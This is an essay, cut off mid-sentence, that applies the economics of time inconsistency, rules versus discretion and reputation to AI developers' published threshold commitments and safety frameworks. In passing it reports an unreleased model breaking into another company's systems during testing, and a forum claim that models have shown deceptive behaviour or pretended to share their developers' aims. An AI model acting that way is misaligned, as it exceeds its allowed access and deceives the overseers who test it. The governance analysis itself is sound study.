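# Time Inconsistency, Rules, Discretion and Escape Clauses in AI Developers' Threshold Commitments

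## What AI developers promise when they set thresholds

A threshold commitment is a published promise by an AI developer to take a stated action if one of its models reaches a stated level of capability or risk. A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. The action is usually to pause the model's development, withhold the model from the public, or add protections before going further. Developers publish these promises in documents generally called safety frameworks, the oldest of which date from late 2023. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

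The idea is also called an "if-then commitment". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American foreign-policy research institute, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare them. The primer's author had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to argue publicly for such policies, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt them. So the primer is an advocate's account, though it includes a long list of limitations.

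### One commitment, step by step

The primer's main example is chemical and biological weapons. Very few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and few of those people want to. The fear is that a model could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, and so give anyone with access to it help that otherwise only a specialist could provide.

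The commitment starts with a capability. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, a model crosses a "tripwire" when its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The notes give rough figures, such as a chance above 10 percent for somebody with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

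Next the developer needs a test. Ideally, it would give one group of novices basic equipment and the model, give a second group the same equipment without the model, and count the successes in each. Nobody can run this experiment, because a success would be a released weapon. Testers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans, though this is slow and expensive. They can also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method in 2024. These questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a good score does not show that a model would make one.

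Either result can be misleading. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or it may look strong because it saw similar questions in training. To guard against hidden ability, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. In most cases the developer makes these judgements itself, and it also bears the burden if the model turns out to have the capability.

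The safeguard in the example has two parts. First, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. Developers train models to refuse such requests, run other programs that watch for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. To test these protections, they can employ a "red team" to try to break them, and count them as sufficient only if the red team fails. Second, the developer must store the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can undo the refusal training.

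The last part of a threshold commitment is the action the developer takes if the safeguard is missing, and without it the rest is only a testing programme. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy or even store a model with the capability until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

Real frameworks have contained clauses of this kind. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and running a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need stronger ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as the Carnegie Endowment summarises it, allowed the company to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only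 those that it rated "high" or lower.

### Who has made such promises, and how firmly

The policies have changed since 2024. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its weapons threshold, which is close to the Carnegie example, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped committing to do on its own everything it thinks the whole industry should do.

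*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, after one of its unreleased models broke into another AI company's systems during testing. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices on safety documentation. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

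The Carnegie Endowment described a version of Google DeepMind's framework that named dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case. By then, sixteen companies had announced that they intended to establish broadly similar frameworks.

Most of these promises are voluntary. Anthropic describes its own policy that way and handles legal duties, such as those under California's law SB 53, in separate documents. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the scheme will need regulation and probably international coordination. Some developers now say much the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the dangers depend partly on whether developers are "willing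 (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants legislation to require this, but for now it depends mostly on developers' willingness.

Developers' threshold promises matter more now than in 2024, when the Carnegie primer could describe the best models as not even close to the proposed tripwires. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In a November stock-market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been met. Anthropic based that finding on what it expects of future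 models, and did not claim to have observed the capability in current ones.

### Why developers promise before they know the results

Developers set thresholds in advance partly to gain lead time. Strong protections take long to build, and dangerous capabilities may arrive quickly, so a developer that waits for a test result before working on security may start too late. A threshold written in advance gives the security team a target and a rough date. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic's report that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of safeguards in time. Test designers also benefit because they know what their tests have to determine.

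Early promises are also easier to agree on. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign the same if-then commitment as someone who never expects them. The first expects it to produce real protections soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing.

But a plan would be enough for hiring and test design. The reason to make a promise, which should hold even when the developer would rather be free of it, is that a test result can affect the developer's judgement. Before the test, a developer can ask how dangerous is too dangerous with no particular product at stake, but afterwards it has a finished model, a launch date and a rival to consider. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published just after the company's stock-market listing, legal experts warned that the demands of being a public company may cloud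 decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

Standards can also slip without any single decision to lower them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists commitments that people might have drafted in 2020, such as pausing if a model shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should therefore pause now. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since nobody made those promises and a list drawn up in hindsight is easy to fit to events. But it does illustrate why written commitments matter, because without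 a text from 2020 nobody can show that standards have slipped.

### Keeping the promise and departing from it

If a developer can drop a promise whenever the promise would constrain it, governments, rivals, employees and the public have no reason to rely on that promise, and it will not restrain the developer when restraint is needed. But a promise that can never be dropped can also cause harm, because the people who wrote it could not foresee everything. Suppose a developer has promised to withdraw any model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability until new protections are ready. Tests show that a model has passed that level in the same week that hospitals are using it to find and repair a flaw that criminals are exploiting. Withdrawing the model on schedule would leave the hospitals open to attack, the kind of harm the promise was supposed to prevent. The difficulty, for AI developers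 and for anyone who relies on them, is to write a promise that allows an exception in the hospital case but still binds the developer in the others.

A commitment is a developer's published promise, such as Anthropic's earlier promise not to deploy or store a model past the threshold without the required safeguards. A departure is any action less strict than the commitment requires. Small departures have already occurred. On its policy history page, Anthropic (2026) lists several that it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

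A developer that does more than its commitment requires is not departing from it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety measures, and that according to Amodei no incident had prompted the delay. No threshold promise prohibited the delay, and Anthropic had in any case clarified in its policy in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

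A departure is justified if the developer and the people relying on the promise would have accepted it in advance, had they foreseen the facts. Keeping the hacking-capable model running for the hospitals alone, until they have repaired the flaw, would probably qualify. Another, smaller item in Anthropic's list might also qualify. The company replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with tests it considered a stronger measure of the same ability, although one reading of the policy required it to change the text first. People relying on the promise wanted to know what the model could do, and a better test helps them find out. The late tests are a little harder to classify. Anthropic explains that the extra days allowed better testing, which is plausible, but only Anthropic judged that reason and its own conclusion that the risk was minimal.

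A developer departs from a promise opportunistically when it breaks the promise because keeping it has become against its interests, even though the promise was meant to hold in that situation. Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model past the weapons threshold until its red team fails to break the protections. A new model passes the threshold, the red team can still break the protections, and investors expect a launch within the month. The developer releases the model and explains that circumstances have changed. No relevant circumstance has changed, since everyone knew from the start that waiting would cost money.

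Some departures fit neither description. The tests that lacked basic techniques look like oversight, because nobody relying on the policy would have agreed to weaker tests and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid a burden. A developer can also amend its promise, which is not a departure, though one can closely follow the other. After the three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well be a good reason, but a delay that used to breach the policy no longer does.

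Most hard cases depend on who could have foreseen what. A developer under pressure will nearly always find a new fact and believe it is important. Competition is the standard example, because a rival's progress hurts the developer and may also weaken the case for holding back. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause allowing a developer to stop adhering if someone outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Writing the exception into the commitment beforehand at least lets outsiders read it and object before anyone needs it.

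Economists and lawyers have spent decades on this problem. A central bank has good reason to promise low inflation, but once firms and workers have set prices and wages based on that promise, it has good reason to allow a little more inflation than it promised. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how tightly to bind the bank, and governments have put their answers into law, some with written exceptions for emergencies, so there is a record of the results. Lawyers have faced the problem with individuals. A patient with a recurring mental illness may, while well, instruct doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they object at the time. This is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, and courts and legislatures have had to decide when the earlier choice should override the later one. Neither case matches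 an AI developer exactly. Unlike a central bank, a developer can lose business to competitors by keeping its promise, and it has no equivalent of Ulysses's crew to hold it to that promise.

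## Time inconsistency: why a good plan is later dropped

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will not be the best one to carry out later, even though the planner's goals and information stay the same. A plan that was best on Monday can stop being best by Friday if other people decide on Tuesday what to do, based on what they expect the planner to do on Friday. Someone acting alone does not face this problem. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s, as Chari recounts in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (1988), that a person whose tastes stay the same has no reason to abandon a plan that was best when it was made.

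### The two-period argument

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the argument its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They had set out to show that governments could steer an economy with optimal control, a method engineers use to steer machines by picking the best action at each moment given the machine's present state. They noticed that the method gave poor results, but thought this a minor problem until the economist C. A. Sims criticised their early analysis. The method works poorly for an economy because people, unlike machines, change what they do today when they expect policy to change later.

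Their simplest case has two periods. The government chooses a policy g₁ in the first period and g₂ in the second, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. A function S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂) measures how well society does, and everybody, including the government, agrees on it. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on g₁ and on the g₂ they expect. Their later decision x₂ depends on x₁ and both policies.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, the government's choice maximises S, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that the government will choose later policies in the same way. The government will not want to change a policy that is consistent in this sense when the time comes, but the policy may still be a bad one.

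When the second period arrives, people have already chosen x₁. The government therefore adjusts g₂ until a further small change would no longer raise S:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0

The symbol ∂S/∂g₂ stands for the change in S that comes directly from a small change in g₂. The other term adds the effect that g₂ has through people's second-period decisions. Now suppose that the government had to choose g₂ at the very start and could not change it afterwards. It would have to count one more effect, because people would see g₂ coming and adjust x₁:

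∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + (∂x₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added part is the response of x₁ to the expected policy, multiplied by the total effect of a change in x₁ on S. The two conditions agree only if people's early decisions do not respond to the expected policy or do not affect S. Otherwise, the plan that was best at the start is no longer best in the second period, and a government free to choose again will drop it.

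In the second period, the government weighs every consequence it can still affect, however distant. It leaves out the effect of g₂ on x₁ only because x₁ is in the past. According to Kydland and Prescott, there is no mechanism to make later policymakers count the effect their choices had on earlier expectations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, that the result needs no conflict of interest between government and citizens, and no unforeseen event. Wiser or kinder officials would not help, because they would face the same choice with x₁ already made. The argument works even if people cannot predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how officials will respond to events.

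### Flood plains, patents and savings

Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off with no houses there, but if houses were built, dams and levees to protect them would be worth the cost. The government announces that it will never build any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will find protection worth the cost once enough of them have moved in, so they build their houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building on the plain as a way out. With no houses to protect, the government would have no reason to break its promise.

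Their other example is patents. Inventors spend money on research because they expect exclusive rights to sell the result. Once the invention exists, the best policy for society is to let everybody copy it, since the research is finished and competition lowers the price. A government that always chose the best action at the moment would therefore refuse patent protection, and inventors would have little reason to invest. Hardly anyone proposes this, and governments write a fixed patent term into law. Economists ask how long that term should be, weighing how much it encourages inventors against the higher prices that buyers pay.

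Settlers move onto the flood plain because they don't believe the government, which then does what they expected, whereas inventors do their work because they believe a promise that the government would gain by breaking. Both patterns occur in AI.

Chari works through a case in which everyone loses even though the government disappoints nobody. People can spend their money now or save it, and the government must later raise a fixed sum from taxes on savings and wages. Taxing wages makes people work less, so the government would rather tax savings as long as people keep saving. If savings grow by a quarter before the tax is due, a government that can bind itself in advance takes 20 percent of the total. This leaves savers with exactly what they put in, and in Chari's model they then save everything they have. A government that cannot bind itself will take all the savings once they exist, because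 by then the tax can no longer discourage saving. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise the full sum from wages, and everyone ends up worse off than if it could have bound itself.

### The inflation bias

Inflation is the case that made the argument famous. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so they hire more people. A central bank can therefore raise employment for a while, but only by producing more inflation than people expected.

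The Academy's paper writes the bank's aims as a formula. A simplified version, with a term added for unforeseen events, is:

loss = (e + k + u − p)² + θp²

Here p is inflation, which the bank controls, and e is the inflation people expected when they set wages. The standing temptation, k, is the amount by which the bank would like employment to exceed its normal level. It is positive because a distortion elsewhere in the economy keeps employment lower than is good for people, so a bank that gives in to the temptation still means well. The shock u, such as a jump in oil prices, averages zero. Nobody knows it when expectations form, but the bank sees it before acting. The weight θ (theta) measures how much the bank dislikes inflation relative to lost employment. All the other quantities are in percentage points, and one point of surprise inflation raises employment by one point. The first bracket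 is the gap between the employment the bank wants and the employment it gets.

A bank with discretion takes e as given, because firms and workers have already signed their contracts, and picks the p with the smallest loss. That is p = λ(e + k + u), where λ = 1/(1 + θ). People can work this out too, so they expect the average p. Since u averages zero, e = λ(e + k), so e = k/θ.

If k = 0.75 and θ = 1, then λ is one half. Inflation averages 0.75 percent, and employment averages its normal level because the bank cannot surprise people on average. The table gives this bank's results in a year without a shock, under four combinations of belief and conduct.

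| What people expect and what the bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Employment compared with normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the bank keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| People believe a promise of zero, and the bank breaks it | 0 | 0.375 | +0.375 | 0.28 |
| People expect the bank to choose freely, and it does | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.13 |
| People expect the bank to choose freely, but it holds inflation at zero | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.25 |

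A bank can halve its loss by breaking a promise that people believe. If nobody believes the promise, the bank still does better by inflating, because holding inflation at zero when wages already allow for 0.75 percent puts people out of work. If people expected 0.375 percent, the bank would deliver about 0.56 percent, and only at 0.75 percent does it deliver what they expected. Its loss is then twice what it would have been if it had made a believed promise that it could not break. Economists call the excess inflation the inflation bias. The bias is larger when the bank cares more about jobs. If θ falls to one half, average inflation doubles to 1.5 percent, but employment still averages its normal level.

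It is uncertain how much of actual inflation time inconsistency explains. The Academy thinks it helps explain why governments in the 1970s kept promising lower inflation and failing to deliver it, but the Academy also describes the oil price rises and slower productivity growth of those years. US inflation averaged 5.2 percent from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 percent from 1990 to about 2018, according to *Time Consistency*, a primer on the economics blog Money and Banking. The fall fits the theory, but the Federal Reserve announced no numerical target until 2012, so a published rule cannot account for most of it. The primer attributes the fall to the Federal Reserve having behaved since 1990 as if it had a target.

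### Four other reasons for dropping a plan

People abandon plans for many reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. The sign of time inconsistency is that a promise has become unattractive only because other people have already acted on what they expected. The promise not to build levees on the flood plain is an example, because levees would be a waste if nobody had built houses there.

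Responding to new information is different from time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott point out that uncertainty is not central to their argument, because a plan can say in advance what to do in each case. A central bank that promised to respond to oil shocks, and does so, is following its plan. Facts that nobody had provided for are harder to deal with. In that case, a departure is justified if the people relying on the promise would have accepted the exception in advance.

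Someone's preferences can also change, or illness or temptation can distort them for a time. Strotz studied people whose tastes shift as a date approaches, so that they plan to save and then spend. Here the question is whether the planner, in their original state of mind, would still want to keep the plan today. A patient who refuses treatment during a manic episode would, when well, want it to go ahead. But the officials in the flood-plain story, even with exactly the goals they had when they made the announcement, would drop their plan and build the levees once they saw the houses.

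A developer may also drop a promise because it fears that rivals will not hold back. One test for this is whether it would keep the promise if it were sure that its rivals would keep similar ones. Time inconsistency, by contrast, can occur without rivals.

Finally, the developer may never have meant to keep the promise. Nobody can inspect its intentions, but its earlier conduct offers some evidence, such as whether it hired the security staff and built the protections the promise required before the threshold came near.

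Several of these reasons can apply to one decision, as they seem to have done in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky (2026) wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he attributes the change mainly to learning from design flaws. One flaw was that people understood the next level of safeguards to include protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves, which he does not think Anthropic could achieve within about two years without something close to a pause.

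That difficulty was foreseeable in 2023, at least if AI progressed quickly, as it did, so it does not count as new information. Karnofsky writes that when he first promoted such policies, he already thought this level of security unachievable if powerful AI came soon. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had repeatedly said so at the time and that employees had dismissed him.

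Fear of rivals clearly played a part. One executive's reason, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky's answer to the question about rivals is close to a yes. He thinks slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure the others would do the same, but he does not find that plausible.

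It is harder to tell whether the company ever meant the promise. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. But some people at Anthropic evidently did mean it. Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, and the company did build the protections that an earlier threshold required.

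### Who acts early on a developer's promise

Whether time inconsistency was also at work depends on how well the economic argument fits an AI developer. Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, and extending their argument to AI companies is an interpretation that goes beyond what they proved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, comes close to making the same connection. It argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if they sincerely intend to, because shareholders press them to cut corners. "Cannot" is probably too strong. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stronger protections in its policy because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company kept that promise without any regulator forcing it to,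 but the protections were much less of a burden than a pause would have been.

The economic argument applies only if people act on the promise before the threshold is reached and cannot undo what they did. Staff are the clearest case, because someone who turns down other work to join a developer for its safety promises cannot get those years back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people made major life decisions based on an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. He and Habryka are both critics, and neither counts how many people were affected. But Karnofsky, who defends the change, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

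Staff also act on a promise by doing the work it calls for. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the new version, that it had hoped the policy would force it to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into giving weapons advice than they would otherwise have been. These protections remained after the company dropped its promise to pause. The public therefore keeps some benefit from engineers having believed in the policy, whereas wage-setters in the inflation model get nothing lasting from believing the central bank.

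Campaigners for AI safety also had a choice between conditional commitments and direct limits on AI development. By Habryka's account, many of them favoured conditional commitments around 2023, and he guesses that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went towards such plans. Karnofsky disputes this, replying that testing models for dangerous abilities predates if-then commitments and has other uses, and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Habryka's figure is a rough impression, but the choice was real, and campaigners cannot easily reverse it because political opportunities pass. In the United States, a 2023 order required the companies building the most powerful models to share safety information with the government, but it lapsed when the administration changed.

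There is less evidence that lawmakers held back because developers had made promises. Karnofsky writes that much of the most promising regulation so far consists of requiring developers to have some policy of this kind, but that no law has come close to requiring a pause. If he is right, lawmakers adopted the part of the promise that was easiest to keep.

Customers may rely on these promises too. A bank might choose a supplier for its safety record and find it expensive to switch. Karnofsky and his critics hardly mention customers, and argue instead about staff and campaigners. Rivals also act early on the promise. Anthropic wanted its policy to start a "race to the top" in which other companies published similar ones, and many did. But rivals can undo much of this, because a company can withdraw a published policy far more easily than a settler can move a house. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an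 analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What the developer gains by departing

In the inflation model, the central bank can raise employment only by creating more inflation than people expected. A developer earns about the same from a new AI model whether or not outsiders expected the launch. The developer could foresee the cost of waiting when it made the promise, and that cost does not depend on whether anyone believed the promise.

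The benefits of making the promise, though, come early. A developer that promises to pause can recruit people who care about safety, and campaigners may spend their effort elsewhere. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from its senior employees' belief that the policy was firm. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has had most of these benefits. Keeping the promise will not bring them again, and pausing would hurt the developer as much as ever. Staff and campaigners are in the same position as the inventors in the patent example. This also matches the two-period argument, in which the government later ignores the effect of its policy on x₁.

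The flood plain example has a counterpart in AI development. Investors fund a developer, and companies build products on its models, largely because they do not expect it to stop. Their investments and products make a pause more damaging. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer can truthfully say that withdrawing it would hurt thousands of businesses. Those businesses depend on the model partly because they never took the developer's promise to pause seriously.

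Governments have faced this problem with large banks. They would like to promise never to rescue one, but in a crisis the alternative may be a depression. During the 2008 crisis, the United States Congress passed a law to fund rescues. The Money and Banking primer concludes that a ban on rescues will not work, and that the only way to prevent them is to ensure that a bank's failure would not be a disaster, through measures such as larger capital reserves. A developer could similarly limit a model to a few customers until it has fully tested the model, so that few people depend on it if the test results are bad.

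A developer's temptation to drop a plan also depends on what it would lose by doing so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts something as a commitment only if going back on it is impossible or would significantly harm the actor. A policy that a company can rewrite by itself only partly meets that standard. Rewriting Anthropic's policy still took effort, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and the new version appeared a year later. Criticism of the change also hurt the company's reputation.

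### Where the comparison breaks down

Kydland and Prescott's result is surprising because things go wrong even though they assume that the government wants what society wants. An AI company has shareholders, and what is good for them may be bad for everyone else. When a developer launches a model that it had promised to withhold, the cause may therefore be an ordinary conflict of interest. Many departures from such promises will probably involve both a conflict of interest and time inconsistency, which call for different remedies. Putting people who care about the public in charge of the decision would reduce the conflict of interest but not the time inconsistency, since the officials in the flood-plain story already care about the public.

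A central bank also has no competitors, whereas a developer that pauses may lose ground to less careful companies, and then the pause might not reduce the danger. Kydland and Prescott's model leaves out competition, so it cannot show whether a developer that gives competition as its reason for dropping a commitment is making excuses.

In the economic models, people are not fooled on average. They expect the bank to inflate, and the harm is that a better outcome was never available. Expectations of Anthropic varied much more. One of its employees had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would some day force the company to pause. In April 2026, Mowshowitz found the odds at about zero in a public betting market that Habryka had set up on the question. When Anthropic dropped the promise, the harm fell mostly on the people who had believed it, and they had probably done the most to help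 the company.

The economic models also assume that everyone can see what the bank did. Statisticians publish the price index, so the bank cannot claim that inflation was zero when it was 3 percent. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, and the science of testing leaves it a lot of room for judgment. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, though he is not a neutral judge. A developer under that pressure can avoid openly breaking its promise by concluding that its model falls just short of the threshold.

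## Rules, discretion and reputation

A binding rule would stop a central bank from dropping a good plan after people have acted on it, but it would also stop the bank from responding to events that nobody planned for. The inflation model includes both the temptation to drop the plan and unexpected events, so it can show when a rule does more good than harm.

### Three regimes in one model

The bank's loss in the model is

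loss = (e + k + u − p)² + θp²

As before, p is actual inflation, e is expected inflation, k is the standing temptation, u is the year's shock and θ is the weight on inflation. A bank that chooses freely offsets a share λ = 1/(1 + θ) of each shock. The earlier table covered a year without a shock. Now suppose there is a shock every year, and let σ² be the variance of the shocks, meaning the average of their squares.

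Under a fixed rule, the bank keeps inflation at zero whatever happens. People expect zero, so the loss in any year is (k + u)². Since the shocks average zero, the average loss is k² + σ².

Under discretion, the bank sets p = k/θ + λu. The term k/θ is the inflation bias, and λu cushions employment against the shock. Employment misses the bank's target by k + (1 − λ)u. Squaring that gap, adding θp² and averaging over the shocks gives an expected loss of k²/(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)σ².

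An ideal rule would cushion shocks without the inflation bias. The bank would promise p = λu, so that inflation responded only to shocks, and keep that promise. People would expect zero inflation on average, and the loss would average k² + (1 − λ)σ², which is lower than under the fixed rule or discretion.

If the ideal rule is out of reach, the bank has to choose between the other two. The fixed rule gives the lower loss when

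k² + σ² < k²/(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)σ²

Collecting the σ² terms on the left and the k² terms on the right gives λσ² < λk²/(1 − λ), and dividing by λ leaves

σ² < k²/(1 − λ)

Haubrich and Ritter (1995) reach the same condition in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*. The table applies it to two banks that face the same shocks, with a variance of 1.5 when the shocks are in percentage points (0.00015 if 1 percent is written as 0.01).

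| | k = 0.75, λ = 0.5 | k = 1.5, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance below which the fixed rule is better | 1.125 | 9 |
| Average loss, fixed rule | 2.06 | 3.75 |
| Average loss, discretion | 1.88 | 9.38 |
| Average loss, ideal rule | 1.31 | 2.63 |

The bank in the left column should keep its discretion, though the advantage is small. The bank in the right column is more tempted to inflate and cares less about inflation (its θ is one third). Its inflation would average 4.5 percent under discretion, so it should take the fixed rule. Either difference alone would have made the rule the better choice.

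The same cut-off applies to single years. With k = 0.75 and λ = 0.5, discretion gives the smaller loss in any year whose shock is larger than about 1.06 points in either direction, and the rule gives the smaller loss in quieter years. Even a bank that was right to choose a fixed rule will therefore have some years in which discretion would have served it better.

For an AI developer, k would be the steady commercial pressure to launch, and u would be whatever the developer failed to foresee when setting the threshold, such as the hospitals that need a hacking-capable model. Nobody can measure either, so the formula cannot determine whether developers should bind themselves. But it does show that unpredictability alone does not justify discretion. Anyone who argues that AI changes too fast for fixed thresholds also has to show that the pressure to launch is weak by comparison, and few people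 who follow the industry would say that it is.

The ideal rule is hard to use because people have to see the shock to know whether the bank kept its promise. A bank that may inflate after a bad shock has a reason to describe every shock as bad. Haubrich and Ritter point out that a complicated rule may lose some of the benefits of commitment because it is harder to check. Escape clauses are meant to keep some of the ideal rule's benefit by allowing only exceptions that outsiders can check. Haubrich and Ritter discuss the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange money for gold at a fixed rate. Some economists read it as a rule with exceptions for wars and financial panics, which anybody could verify. An AI developer, by contrast, usually finds its reasons to relax a threshold in its own test results.

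### Handing the decision to someone stricter

In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy that needs no rule, in which the government hands monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and then leaves the banker alone.

Suppose the public's θ is 1 and the banker's is 2, with k = 0.75 and a variance of 1.5 as before. The banker's λ is one third, so the banker sets p = 0.375 + u/3, whereas somebody with the public's preferences would set p = 0.75 + u/2. The banker's bias is half as large, but the banker also responds less to shocks. The table shows the effect on the public's loss, still measured with the public's θ of 1.

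| Who decides | Average inflation | Response to a one-point shock | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares the public's θ of 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| A stricter banker, θ = 2 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| A very strict banker, θ = 10 | 0.075 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| Nobody (fixed rule at zero) | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

The banker with θ = 2 does better than discretion or the fixed rule. In this example, the best θ is about 2.2, and a banker much stricter than that ignores shocks that the public would want to cushion.

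As argued in the previous section, putting public-spirited people in charge would not cure time inconsistency. Rogoff's proposal is consistent with this, because his banker does not share the public's aims. The equivalent at an AI company would be a person or board that has power over launches and fears an accident more than the public does. Being less interested in profit than the shareholders would not be enough.

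The delegate also has to be safe from dismissal. Once people have set wages expecting only 0.375 percent inflation, a government with the public's preferences would like more, so it has a reason every year to overrule the banker. Delegation therefore works only as well as the promise not to interfere. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect its public mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's stock-market filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right, the trust is not much like Rogoff's banker.

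### Loss of trust as a penalty

Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a central bank with full discretion may still keep a promise of low inflation if breaking it would lose people's trust. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, summarizes the general result that concern for reputation can discipline a policymaker who is not bound by a rule, if the situation repeats and people are not too impatient.

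In the case without shocks, people believe the bank's promise of zero inflation until the bank breaks it. They then expect inflation of k/θ for one year, and the bank produces that rate. After that year they trust the bank again.

Keeping the promise costs the bank k² this year, and breaking it costs (1 − λ)k², so the bank gains λk² by breaking it. Next year the bank's loss is k²/(1 − λ) when it could have been k², an extra loss of λk²/(1 − λ). Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the weight the bank gives today to a loss one year away. The bank keeps its promise if

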